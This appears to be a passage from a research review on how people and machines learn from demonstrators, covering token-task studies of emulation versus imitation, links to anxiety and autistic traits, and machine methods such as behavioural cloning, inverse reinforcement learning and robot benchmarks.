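On each of 160 trials, the participant watched another player choose one of two boxes and receive an orange or blue token. The other player knew which colour was valuable but was still learning which box gave it more often. The participant then chose a colour and received between 0 and 99 points. Each box gave its usual colour 80% of the time in some periods and 60% in others. The valuable colour changed once in each block of 20 trials. Its chance of paying out was sometimes clearly higher than the other colour's and sometimes only slightly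 higher.

Participants couldn't copy the other player's choice because he picked boxes and they picked colours. They had to work out which colour he wanted, so observational learning in this task is close to emulation. Suppose he keeps choosing a box that usually gives orange, but this time it gives blue. Someone who infers his goal will choose orange, whereas someone who goes for the colour he just received will choose blue.

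In the dynamic arbitration model, control shifts towards whichever way of learning has been making smaller prediction errors. *Neuro-computational Mechanism of Reliability-based Arbitration between Observational and Experiential Learning*, a conference poster by Wu, Charpentier and O'Doherty, adapts this model. The observational error is 1 minus the probability that the participant gave to the token that appeared. The experiential error is the usual reward prediction error, with the reward counted as 1 or 0. If a participant gave an 80% chance to the token that appeared, the observational error is 0.2. If she then chooses a colour she values at 0.7 and wins nothing, the experiential error is −0.7. The model ignores the sign, so it treats observation as the more reliable guide for now.

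Participants chose the valuable colour 58% of the time in the first study and 60% in the second, so the task was hard. When observation and their own rewards pointed to different colours, they followed observation about half the time (51.5% and 49.3%). They relied on observation less when the boxes had recently behaved inconsistently, and more when their own results had been inconsistent. A large recent win made them rely more on their own rewards.

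These shifts fit dynamic arbitration, but Charpentier and colleagues acknowledge that a constant mixture would also produce some of them, because inconsistent results leave the two colours with similar values. The even machines in the token task caused the same problem, but this time the researchers also fitted the constant mixture. Across participants as a whole, the two models performed about equally well. The constant mixture scored slightly better on a measure that penalizes parameters, by an average of 0.2 points per person in the first study and 1.1 in the second. Dynamic arbitration was slightly better at predicting choices left out of the fitting, by 0.2 and 0.1 percentage points.

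The researchers therefore assigned each person to the model that explained her choices best.

| Best model | Study 1 (126 people) | Study 2 (493 people) |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 19.8% | 16.8% |
| Own rewards only | 16.7% | 4.9% |
| Observation only | 31.8% | 19.3% |
| Constant mixture | 11.1% | 32.5% |
| Dynamic arbitration | 20.6% | 26.6% |

After the valuable colour changed, the non-learners didn't improve and the dynamic arbitrators improved fastest. Dynamic arbitrators also changed strategy more than the constant-mixture group between the trials that most favoured observation and those that most favoured experience (by 1.7 standard deviations in the first study and 0.84 in the second). The researchers had used the same choices to form the groups, which makes this difference less impressive. People who happened to vary more would have been more likely to end up in the dynamic group.

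The dynamic group stood out mainly for its response to inconsistency in its own rewards. Both mixture groups relied less on observation when the boxes were inconsistent, and only the first study found a clear difference between them in this respect. So the evidence for a changing balance is weakest for the part of the task closest to goal emulation.

Charpentier, Wu and O'Doherty also scanned 32 people doing a version of the task with pearls and shells, the work reported on the poster, which has not been peer reviewed. The dynamic model fitted best. Activity in the dmPFC and dorsolateral prefrontal cortex followed the observational error, and activity in the ventral striatum and ventromedial prefrontal cortex followed the reward error. The researchers claim support for arbitration based on reliability, but finding separate errors for two ways of learning shows only that the brain may use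 both. They list the search for brain signals of reliability itself as the next step.

### Anxiety and the people who didn't learn

Charpentier and colleagues also asked participants about depression, anxiety, social anxiety and autism-like traits. They used factor analysis to extract eight dimensions from the answers of 568 people across the two studies, and the groups differed on two of them. Non-learners had more autism-like traits than people with a constant mixture (by about half a standard deviation, p = 0.007). People who learned only from observation also had more of these traits than the constant-mixture group, but the evidence was weaker (p = 0.049). Dynamic arbitrators had more trait anxiety, a general tendency to be anxious, than non-learners (by 0.64 standard deviations, p < 0.001).

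The anxiety result is surprising because the researchers cite earlier work in which anxious people had trouble adapting to changes in uncertainty, yet here more anxious people adapted more. This could be because anxious participants take an online task more seriously. The result needs to be replicated before other research relies much on it, since the comparison was one of many and the researchers had no specific prediction in this direction.

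In both 2024 studies, the non-learners scored higher on autism-like traits. Carelessness may be one reason. Someone who clicks at random in the task will look like a non-learner. If she also answers the questionnaire at random, her answers will average out near the middle of the scale, which is above most people's scores for autism-like traits. Careless participants could therefore create a correlation between traits and poor learning that doesn't exist among people who were paying attention.

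Careless responding could explain some or all of the correlation of −0.11 that Wu and colleagues found between traits and emulation, depending on how much careless participants differed from the others. Suppose that 15% of participants were careless, and that traits and emulation were unrelated within both groups. If the careless participants averaged half a standard deviation higher on traits and a full standard deviation lower on emulation, the correlation in the whole sample would be about −0.06, roughly half the observed value. To produce −0.11, they would have to differ by a full standard deviation on both.

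Wu and colleagues excluded participants at several stages, and the correlation was about the same size after they controlled for random choice and habits. In the other study, the non-learners had relatively low trait anxiety, whereas random answers would probably have raised their anxiety scores too. So carelessness probably doesn't explain the whole correlation, although it may have made it larger.

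The link may also not be specific to social learning, since less emulation could be a sign of a more general difference in how people approach such tasks. Knep (2024), a master's thesis at the University of Minnesota, raises the possibility that differences in executive function, the mental control people use to plan and stay on task, contribute to autistic traits in the general population. In *Autistic traits relate to reduced reward sensitivity in learning from point-light displays*, people learned from moving dots that were social in one condition and non-social in the other. Those with more autistic traits learned about as well as others, but a fitted model suggested that they responded less to wins. Wu told Dolan that she wants to test whether the traits are also linked to differences in non-social learning.

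### How well can one person's strategy be measured?

Researchers usually check their estimates with parameter recovery. They simulate choices from known parameter values, fit the model to those choices, and see whether they get the same values back. Charpentier and colleagues did this for all five of their models and found high correlations between the original and recovered values. They also found that model comparison always identified the model that had generated the choices, with an exceedance probability of 1.

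That second result is about groups, so the comparison could have identified the most common model in a simulated sample while putting a fair number of individuals in the wrong group. The shares in the table are a reason for caution, because they differ between the two studies far more than would be expected by chance (p < 0.001 on a chi-squared test). The share of people who used only their own rewards fell by more than two thirds, and the share with a constant mixture nearly tripled. The two samples may really have been different, but the method fits everyone together, so it tends to assign borderline people to whichever models are common in their sample, which can enlarge small differences between samples.

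A simpler measure, the share of choices that followed observation, helps show how much of the variation is noise. Its standard deviation across people was 0.095 in the first study and 0.107 in the second. If the two ways of learning disagreed on half of the 160 trials, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 0.056, even among people with identical tendencies. Noise would then account for roughly a third of the variance in the first study and a quarter in the second. Much of the rest could reflect real differences between people, but a single person's score is only a rough guide to what that person usually does.

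Even perfect recovery wouldn't show that a person's strategy is stable. Researchers would have to test the same people again some weeks later, and both of Wu and colleagues' samples were cross-sectional. Wu's doctoral thesis at Caltech, *Large-Scale Computational Phenotyping of Social Cognition in Autism* (2026), includes the token-task study and a separate study of how stable autistic trait scores are when people retake the questionnaire. Emulation bias, the other measure in the correlation, needs the same retesting, especially since Wu has suggested to Dolan that the task might one day help to diagnose autism.

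Unreliable estimates also make correlations look weaker than they are. If stable differences between people account for half of the variation in estimated emulation bias and 90% of the variation in trait scores, a true correlation of −0.18 would show up as about −0.12. The real link may therefore be somewhat stronger than the published one, but it would still be weak, and far too weak to support conclusions about an individual.

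### Traits are not diagnoses

Wu and colleagues did not confirm whether any of their participants were autistic, and Wu told Dolan that the findings apply only to autistic traits as a dimension of personality. *Phenotypical divergence between self-reported and clinically ascertained autism*, by Gu, Banker and colleagues, supports this caution. The study compared 56 people whom clinicians had diagnosed in person with two online groups, one high and one low in self-reported autistic traits (PsyPost, *These 5 recent neuroscience psychology studies reveal surprising insights into autism*). The diagnosed people and the online high scorers differed in their social interactions and mental health symptoms (Dolan, 2025, *New study finds online self-reports may not accurately reflect clinical autism diagnoses*).

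Studies of diagnosed people give mixed support to the idea that autism involves less goal inference. Rosenthal, Hutcherson and colleagues (2019), in *Deconstructing Theory-of-Mind Impairment in High-Functioning Adults with Autism*, found that autistic adults had specific difficulty using other people's beliefs to learn their intentions. The parameters of their model also correlated with symptom severity. This finding is the closest match to the token-task result, but the token task does not require reasoning about false or uncertain beliefs, because the demonstrator always knows which token is valuable.

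A more recent study found a much smaller difference. Dolan (2026), in *Unpredictable preferences, not flawed learning, drive social misunderstandings in autism*, describes experiments by Shannon Cahalan and colleagues in which people guessed how much a teenager liked various foods and activities, and saw the real answer after each guess. The 202 autistic teenagers used the same learning strategy as the 191 non-autistic adults, adjusting their guesses according to how similar the items were. In 2021, Gabriela Rosenblau, the senior author of the new study, reported that autistic participants relied on their own likes and dislikes instead. In the new study, both groups found autistic teenagers harder to predict because their preferences were more varied.

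Within the autistic group, those with more autistic traits took longer to adjust to feedback, which is compatible with Wu and colleagues' result. But participants saw the other person's preferences directly and didn't have to infer them from choices. The comparison between groups also can't separate the effects of autism and age, because the autistic participants were teenagers and the others were adults.

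Other studies seem to show the opposite of Wu and colleagues' result. In *Reduced Mimicry to Virtual Reality Avatars in Autism Spectrum Disorder*, autistic adults copied an avatar's movements less than other adults but pointed to the right targets about equally often, which the researchers describe as intact emulation. Among the autistic children in *Evaluating Computerised Assessment of Motor Imitation (CAMI) for identifying autism-specific difficulties*, those with more pronounced autism were worse at copying movements.

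Much of this conflict arises because studies use the two words differently. These studies measured how well people matched a movement or reached a visible target, so nobody had to infer a hidden goal. An autistic person could find it easy to see which target someone points at, harder to reproduce the arm movement, and harder still to work out why that person chose the target. Of these three abilities, the token task measures only the last, though it also measures the copying of choices.

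If autistic people do infer goals less from what others do, attention may be part of the reason. In another study in Wu's thesis, more than 1,300 adults watched videos of people talking while the researchers tracked their eyes remotely. Autistic participants looked less at whoever was speaking and more at irrelevant distractions, and low social motivation didn't explain this. An observer who misses some of the demonstrator's choices has less evidence about the goal, but she could still copy the last choice she noticed. Adding eye tracking to the token task would show whether people with more autistic traits see less of the evidence or infer less from the same evidence.

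### What becomes of the average observer?

The 2020 model described an observer who divides control between emulation and imitation. If people differ as much as the 2024 studies suggest, this description may fit the average but few real people. If half of a group always emulated and half always imitated, both kinds of information would predict the group's choices, and the average arbitration weight would be close to 0.5, even though nobody combined the two strategies. The 2020 simulations don't rule this out, because they compared groups in which everyone followed the same model.

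Such a group could also seem to change strategy. Because the score doesn't depend on who made which choice, the group's averages would exactly match those of the earlier hypothetical observer, who always gave each strategy half the control but seemed to switch when the machines became more alike.

The 2020 data already showed signs of this variety. In the first study that year, the arbitration weights had a standard deviation of about 0.26 across people, close to the 0.29 expected if they were spread evenly between 0 and 1. Still, some people probably do combine strategies. Wu and colleagues found a mixture group in the token task itself, and in the task with boxes and colours the two mixture models together covered 32% of people in the first study and 59% in the second. The 2020 model may describe these people fairly well, though there is still doubt about whether their weights really change.

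Differences between people also affect the brain results. The 2020 analysis calculated emulation reliability for every participant, including any who were only copying. Those participants wouldn't have been making that calculation themselves, so including them would weaken the average signal. The two groups may also have contained different numbers of imitators, which is another possible reason why the imitation signals appeared in only one of them. If 30% of people are imitators, a sample of 30 could easily contain anywhere from 4 to 14. But the imitation-only model predicted choices about equally well in both groups, so the second group probably didn't have far fewer imitators than the first.

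Fitting the five models from 2024 to data from the 60 people who were scanned would help to show why the vlPFC tracks the reliability of emulation. If it does so to help arbitrate between imitation and emulation, the signal should be strongest in people who mix the two strategies. If the signal is just as strong in people who only emulate, it more likely reflects how sure they are of their inference.

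## The same choice in machine learning, 2000 to 2026

Engineers often find it easier to show a machine what to do than to write a reward that captures it. Like a human observer, a machine that learns from demonstrations can either copy the demonstrator's actions or infer the goal behind them. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, describe this as the difference between asking how an expert solves a task and asking why. Machine-learning researchers use "imitation learning" for both behavioural cloning, which corresponds to copying, and inverse RL, which corresponds to goal inference.

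### Copying as prediction

Behavioural cloning treats copying as a prediction problem. The training data are pairs, each consisting of a situation $s$ and the action $a$ that the demonstrator took in it. A neural network with adjustable settings $\theta$ gives every possible action a probability $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$, and training changes the settings to make the demonstrator's actions as probable as possible:

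$$\max_\theta \sum_i \log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid s_i)$$

Psychologists use the same principle when they fit a model to a participant's choices. Zare, Kebria and colleagues explain in *A Survey of Imitation Learning* (2023) that the method needs many demonstrations but no knowledge of how the environment works, and that it takes little computation to train.

When the machine acts for itself, a small error takes it into a situation slightly unlike any in the demonstrations. Its predictions are worse there, so its next error is likely to be larger. Researchers call this covariate shift. If a car trained to copy a driver drifts towards the kerb, it may have no example of how to steer back, because the driver never drifted. Even rare errors matter. A car that makes ten decisions a second and gets one in a thousand wrong has about a 70% chance of making at least one error in two minutes.

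In one remedy, called DAgger, the machine acts, the demonstrator says what he would have done in the situations it reached, and his answers are added to the training data. This deals with the cause of the problem, but it is hard work for the demonstrator, who may respond late or inaccurately.

Cloning can also learn the wrong pattern. A driver who is braking usually keeps braking, so a network given the driver's recent actions can predict the next one well by repeating the last. Zare and colleagues call this the copycat problem. Once the network is driving, the action it repeats is its own, so a car that has stopped may stay stopped.

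### Recovering the reward

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the alternative to copying actions in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). They also identified the main difficulty with inverse RL, that many rewards usually fit the same behaviour. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* points out that a reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour. To choose among the rewards that fit, Ng and Russell preferred those that make the demonstrator's behaviour look much better than other behaviour.

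Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this into a way of learning to act. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as being in the right-hand lane or hitting another car. Let $\mu_E$ list how much of each feature the demonstrator accumulates (with later moments counting for less), and let $\mu_j$ be the same list for the machine's $j$-th attempt. The algorithm looks for the weights $w$ under which the demonstrator beats every attempt so far by the widest margin:

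$$\max_{\|w\| \le 1} \; \min_j \; w \cdot (\mu_E - \mu_j)$$

The machine then computes the best behaviour for those weights, adds it to the list of attempts, and repeats until the margin is negligible. Suppose the demonstrator scores 0 for collisions and 0.6 for the right-hand lane, and the machine's first attempt scores 0.1 and 0.3. The first guess at the weights is −0.32 for collisions and 0.95 for the right-hand lane.

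Abbeel and Ng compared this with copying on a simulated grid of 128 by 128 squares, divided into 64 regions, a few of which carried a reward. The copying program repeated the demonstrator's action on any square where it had seen him act, and moved at random elsewhere. The inverse RL program came close to the demonstrator's performance after far fewer demonstrations, because it had to learn only 64 weights, while the copying program needed an example for each of 16,384 squares.

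In a driving simulator, the algorithm learned each of five styles from two minutes of demonstration. One was "nasty", in which the driver hit as many cars as possible. The algorithm gave collisions a positive weight (0.234), and its own driving scored 0.133 for them, compared with the demonstrator's 0.117. In another style, the driver stayed in the middle lane and ignored the other cars. The algorithm gave collisions a slightly positive weight (0.009) here too, although the driver supposedly didn't care about them. Someone who ignores cars and someone who mildly enjoys hitting them would drive much the same way in that lane, but they would behave differently on a road with two equally good lanes, one empty and one full of cars.

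Abbeel and Ng guaranteed that a machine that matches the demonstrator's features will earn about as much reward as he does, however he weights those features, provided that his reward depends only on them. They did not claim to recover his true weights. The guarantee applies only to the environment in which he gave the demonstrations, and if the options change, the wrong weights can matter a lot.

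The ambiguity remains even with unlimited data from one environment, and the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) still calls the problem ill-posed. In 2021, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch showed that watching a demonstrator pursue the same reward in sufficiently different environments can resolve the ambiguity for a class of problems in which the demonstrator's choices are partly random. The changing pairs of machines in the token task have a similar effect.

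Inverse RL also needs a model of how the demonstrator's behaviour follows from what he wants. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability And Misspecification In Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that no simple model fully captures this relationship in people. Suppose the demonstrator in the token task wants green but takes B over A by mistake. An observer who assumes that he never errs and never changes his goal will set the probability of green to 0, and no later choice can raise it. If she allows for mistakes one time in ten, the probability falls from 0.33 to 0.05, then rises to 0.82 after he takes A over B twice. But allowing for random mistakes doesn't account for other influences on his choices. If the colleague at the restaurant keeps ordering the platter because the waiter always recommends it, the newcomer will become steadily more confident that she loves seafood.

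### How far the human strategies correspond

| Strategy in people | Closest machine method | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| One-step imitation | Behavioural cloning | The observer remembers recent choices, while a cloned network learns which action goes with each situation |
| Emulation in the token task | Inverse RL | The observer considers three known goals and a perfect demonstrator, while the algorithm searches a large space of rewards and may have to allow for errors |
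| Arbitration | Methods that change control when uncertain | The machine may hand control to a person instead of choosing between copying and goal inference |

One-step imitation is so simple that it resembles the copycat problem more than successful cloning. Abbeel and Ng's copying program is also similar to Levy and colleagues' version of one-step imitation, since both choose at random when they have nothing to copy. A modern cloned network instead generalizes from similar situations, sometimes well.

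Cloning and inverse RL differ in how engineers train a system, but not necessarily in what the system ends up computing. Engineers could train a large network to predict the next choices of thousands of demonstrators in the token task from their past choices and the colours on the machines. To predict as well as possible, the network would have to track which token is valuable, so it might learn to do something very like goal inference even though it was trained only to copy. Researchers would have to test its behaviour to find out.

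### Methods that combine the two

In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) made an assistant that helps someone build a house in the game Minecraft. The assistant does not know what the house should look like. There were more than $10^{400}$ possible goals, compared with fewer than 20 in earlier work of this kind. One neural network predicts what the person will do next and whether placing or breaking a block would be correct. A search program uses both predictions to choose the assistant's actions.

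Laidlaw and colleagues tested the assistant on 1,000 building tasks with houses not used in training. Its partner was a simulated person whose behaviour was learned mainly by imitation, so the system combined a model of human behaviour based on copying with inference about the goal.

| Builder | House completed | Actions by the simulated person | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated person alone | 70.8% | 200 | None |
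| With an assistant trained by ordinary RL | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| With AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

Real players also needed fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They rated it considerably more helpful than an assistant trained mainly by copying, and nearly as helpful as an expert human. When a player broke a block because the walls were too high, the assistant lowered the rest of the wall. Copying works poorly in this game, even though the player and the assistant have the same goal, because the assistant should do what the player has not yet done. AssistanceZero still depends on an accurate model of what people do, and Laidlaw and colleagues regard this as one of the main obstacles to using such methods more widely.

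In *Act with Intent* (2026), a vision-language model infers an intention from each demonstration, and a robot learns to reconstruct that intention before it acts. This adds some goal inference to what is otherwise copying. But the robot uses a single intention each time and cannot represent that it might be wrong or revise it when events contradict it, so it lacks anything like emulation reliability. The training also uses only successful demonstrations, although failures and corrections can be especially informative about what someone was trying to do.

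Other methods do respond to uncertainty. In one described by Zare and colleagues, engineers train several networks to copy the same demonstrations and measure how much the networks disagree. Disagreement is usually greatest in unfamiliar situations, so the machine learns to avoid those and to copy the demonstrator in familiar ones. Another method, ThriftyDAgger, hands control to a person when a situation is new or likely to end in failure, within a fixed limit on interventions. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis also review methods that reduce the demonstrator's influence when the demonstrator's data seem unreliable. These methods determine how far to trust copying, which is half of the arbitration problem, but they don't weigh copying against an inferred goal.

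### Do current systems copy or infer?

The clearest tests so far involve robots. Vision-language-action models learn, largely from demonstrations, to turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Several succeed more than 90% of the time on LIBERO, a standard set of simulated tasks. But Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that the test tasks are almost identical to the training tasks. They changed the tasks in various ways and ran three leading models 50 times on each changed task.

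When the researchers moved the objects, success mostly fell to zero. The best result was 38%, for the model pi0.5 on one group of tasks. The robot arm typically reached for the place where the object had been during training. Unlike the token task, this test separates copying a choice from copying a position, and the robots copied the position. They also reached for a bottle of salad dressing when it was absent, and picked it up when it was present but the instruction was a meaningless string of letters. These last two results are weaker evidence because neither situation has a correct action.

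*LIBERO-Plus* (2025) better tests whether a goal controls behaviour. The researchers changed only the instruction, so that it named a different object already in the scene, and the robot nearly always went for the original object. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) argues that robots take a different shortcut, in which the instruction overrides what they see. The two explanations could hold for different models or tasks, and in both a familiar cue triggers a familiar movement.

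A robot can understand a goal and still fail through clumsiness, for example by dropping an object. *From Intention to Execution* (2025) therefore gave its set of 50 simulated tasks a separate measure of what the robot was trying to do.

All these tests give the robot its goal in words, so they show whether it uses a goal, not whether it can infer one by watching. Still, a system that ignores a stated goal is unlikely to act on an unstated one. The results also may not apply to newer systems. *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (2026) reports a model whose average success on the ordinary LIBERO tasks was 74.4% when it reasoned at length and 21.9% when it reasoned briefly. The amount of reasoning should matter much less to a model that replays stored movements, so this one may solve the tasks differently, though not necessarily by inferring goals.

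For models that work with language and images, *Beyond Description* (2025) includes questions that come closer to testing emulation, such as what overall goal lies behind a series of scattered actions and how the actions would change if the goal did. But a model could answer such questions correctly and still copy when it has to act. *Position* (2024), a critique of tests of whether language models understand other minds, argues that most of these tests measure how well a model predicts another agent's behaviour, not how well it chooses its response.

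The token task requires both, and researchers could give it to a language model entirely in text. Trials where imitation favours B and emulation favours C would show which strategy better describes the model's choices. A second version could give the model different goals from the demonstrator's, as in the 2017 study. Children tend to copy intended actions and leave out apparent mistakes, and *Imitation versus Innovation* (2023) suggested checking whether large models do the same.

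### Should machines fall back on copying?

A simple rule for machines, based on the 2020 model, would be to act on the inferred goal when the demonstrator's actions reveal it clearly, and otherwise to copy the actions. This has some appeal because the two methods have different weaknesses.

Engineers would probably want a different measure of reliability, though, because the one in the 2020 model also depends on how alike the slot machines are. A learning system could instead measure its uncertainty about the goal directly. It should also check whether the inferred goal predicts what the demonstrator does next, as the 2014 model of habits and plans checks its own predictions. Otherwise, a wrong model of the demonstrator could make it confident about the wrong goal. Because the 2020 behavioural data may reflect a constant mixture of strategies, engineers would have to justify any such rule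 by how well learning systems perform with it, rather than by assuming that people use it.

Copying was a safe fallback in the token task largely because the demonstrator was always right and shared the observer's goal. Goal inference isn't safe by itself either, since Abbeel and Ng's algorithm learned to hit cars from the nasty driver. A machine has to infer the demonstrator's goal and separately determine whether to adopt it.

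Copying also requires the demonstrator's situation to match the learner's. The even mixes in the token task made goal inference less useful without making copying harder. Outside the laboratory, a machine's estimate of the goal is likely to be uncertain in unfamiliar situations, where cloning also fails. The machine would then fall back on copying when copying is least reliable.

A learner that can also learn from its own rewards has an advantage. In Keßler and colleagues' simulations, learners that had built a map while following the expert recovered even when two of the rewards swapped places after the expert left. None of the simulated learners inferred goals, so the study can't show whether inferring them would have worked even better.

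Machines can have fallbacks other than copying. ThriftyDAgger asks a person for help, and an assistant that doesn't know what its user wants can wait for more evidence. Participants in the token task could neither ask nor wait, so we can't tell from their choices whether copying is better than asking or waiting.
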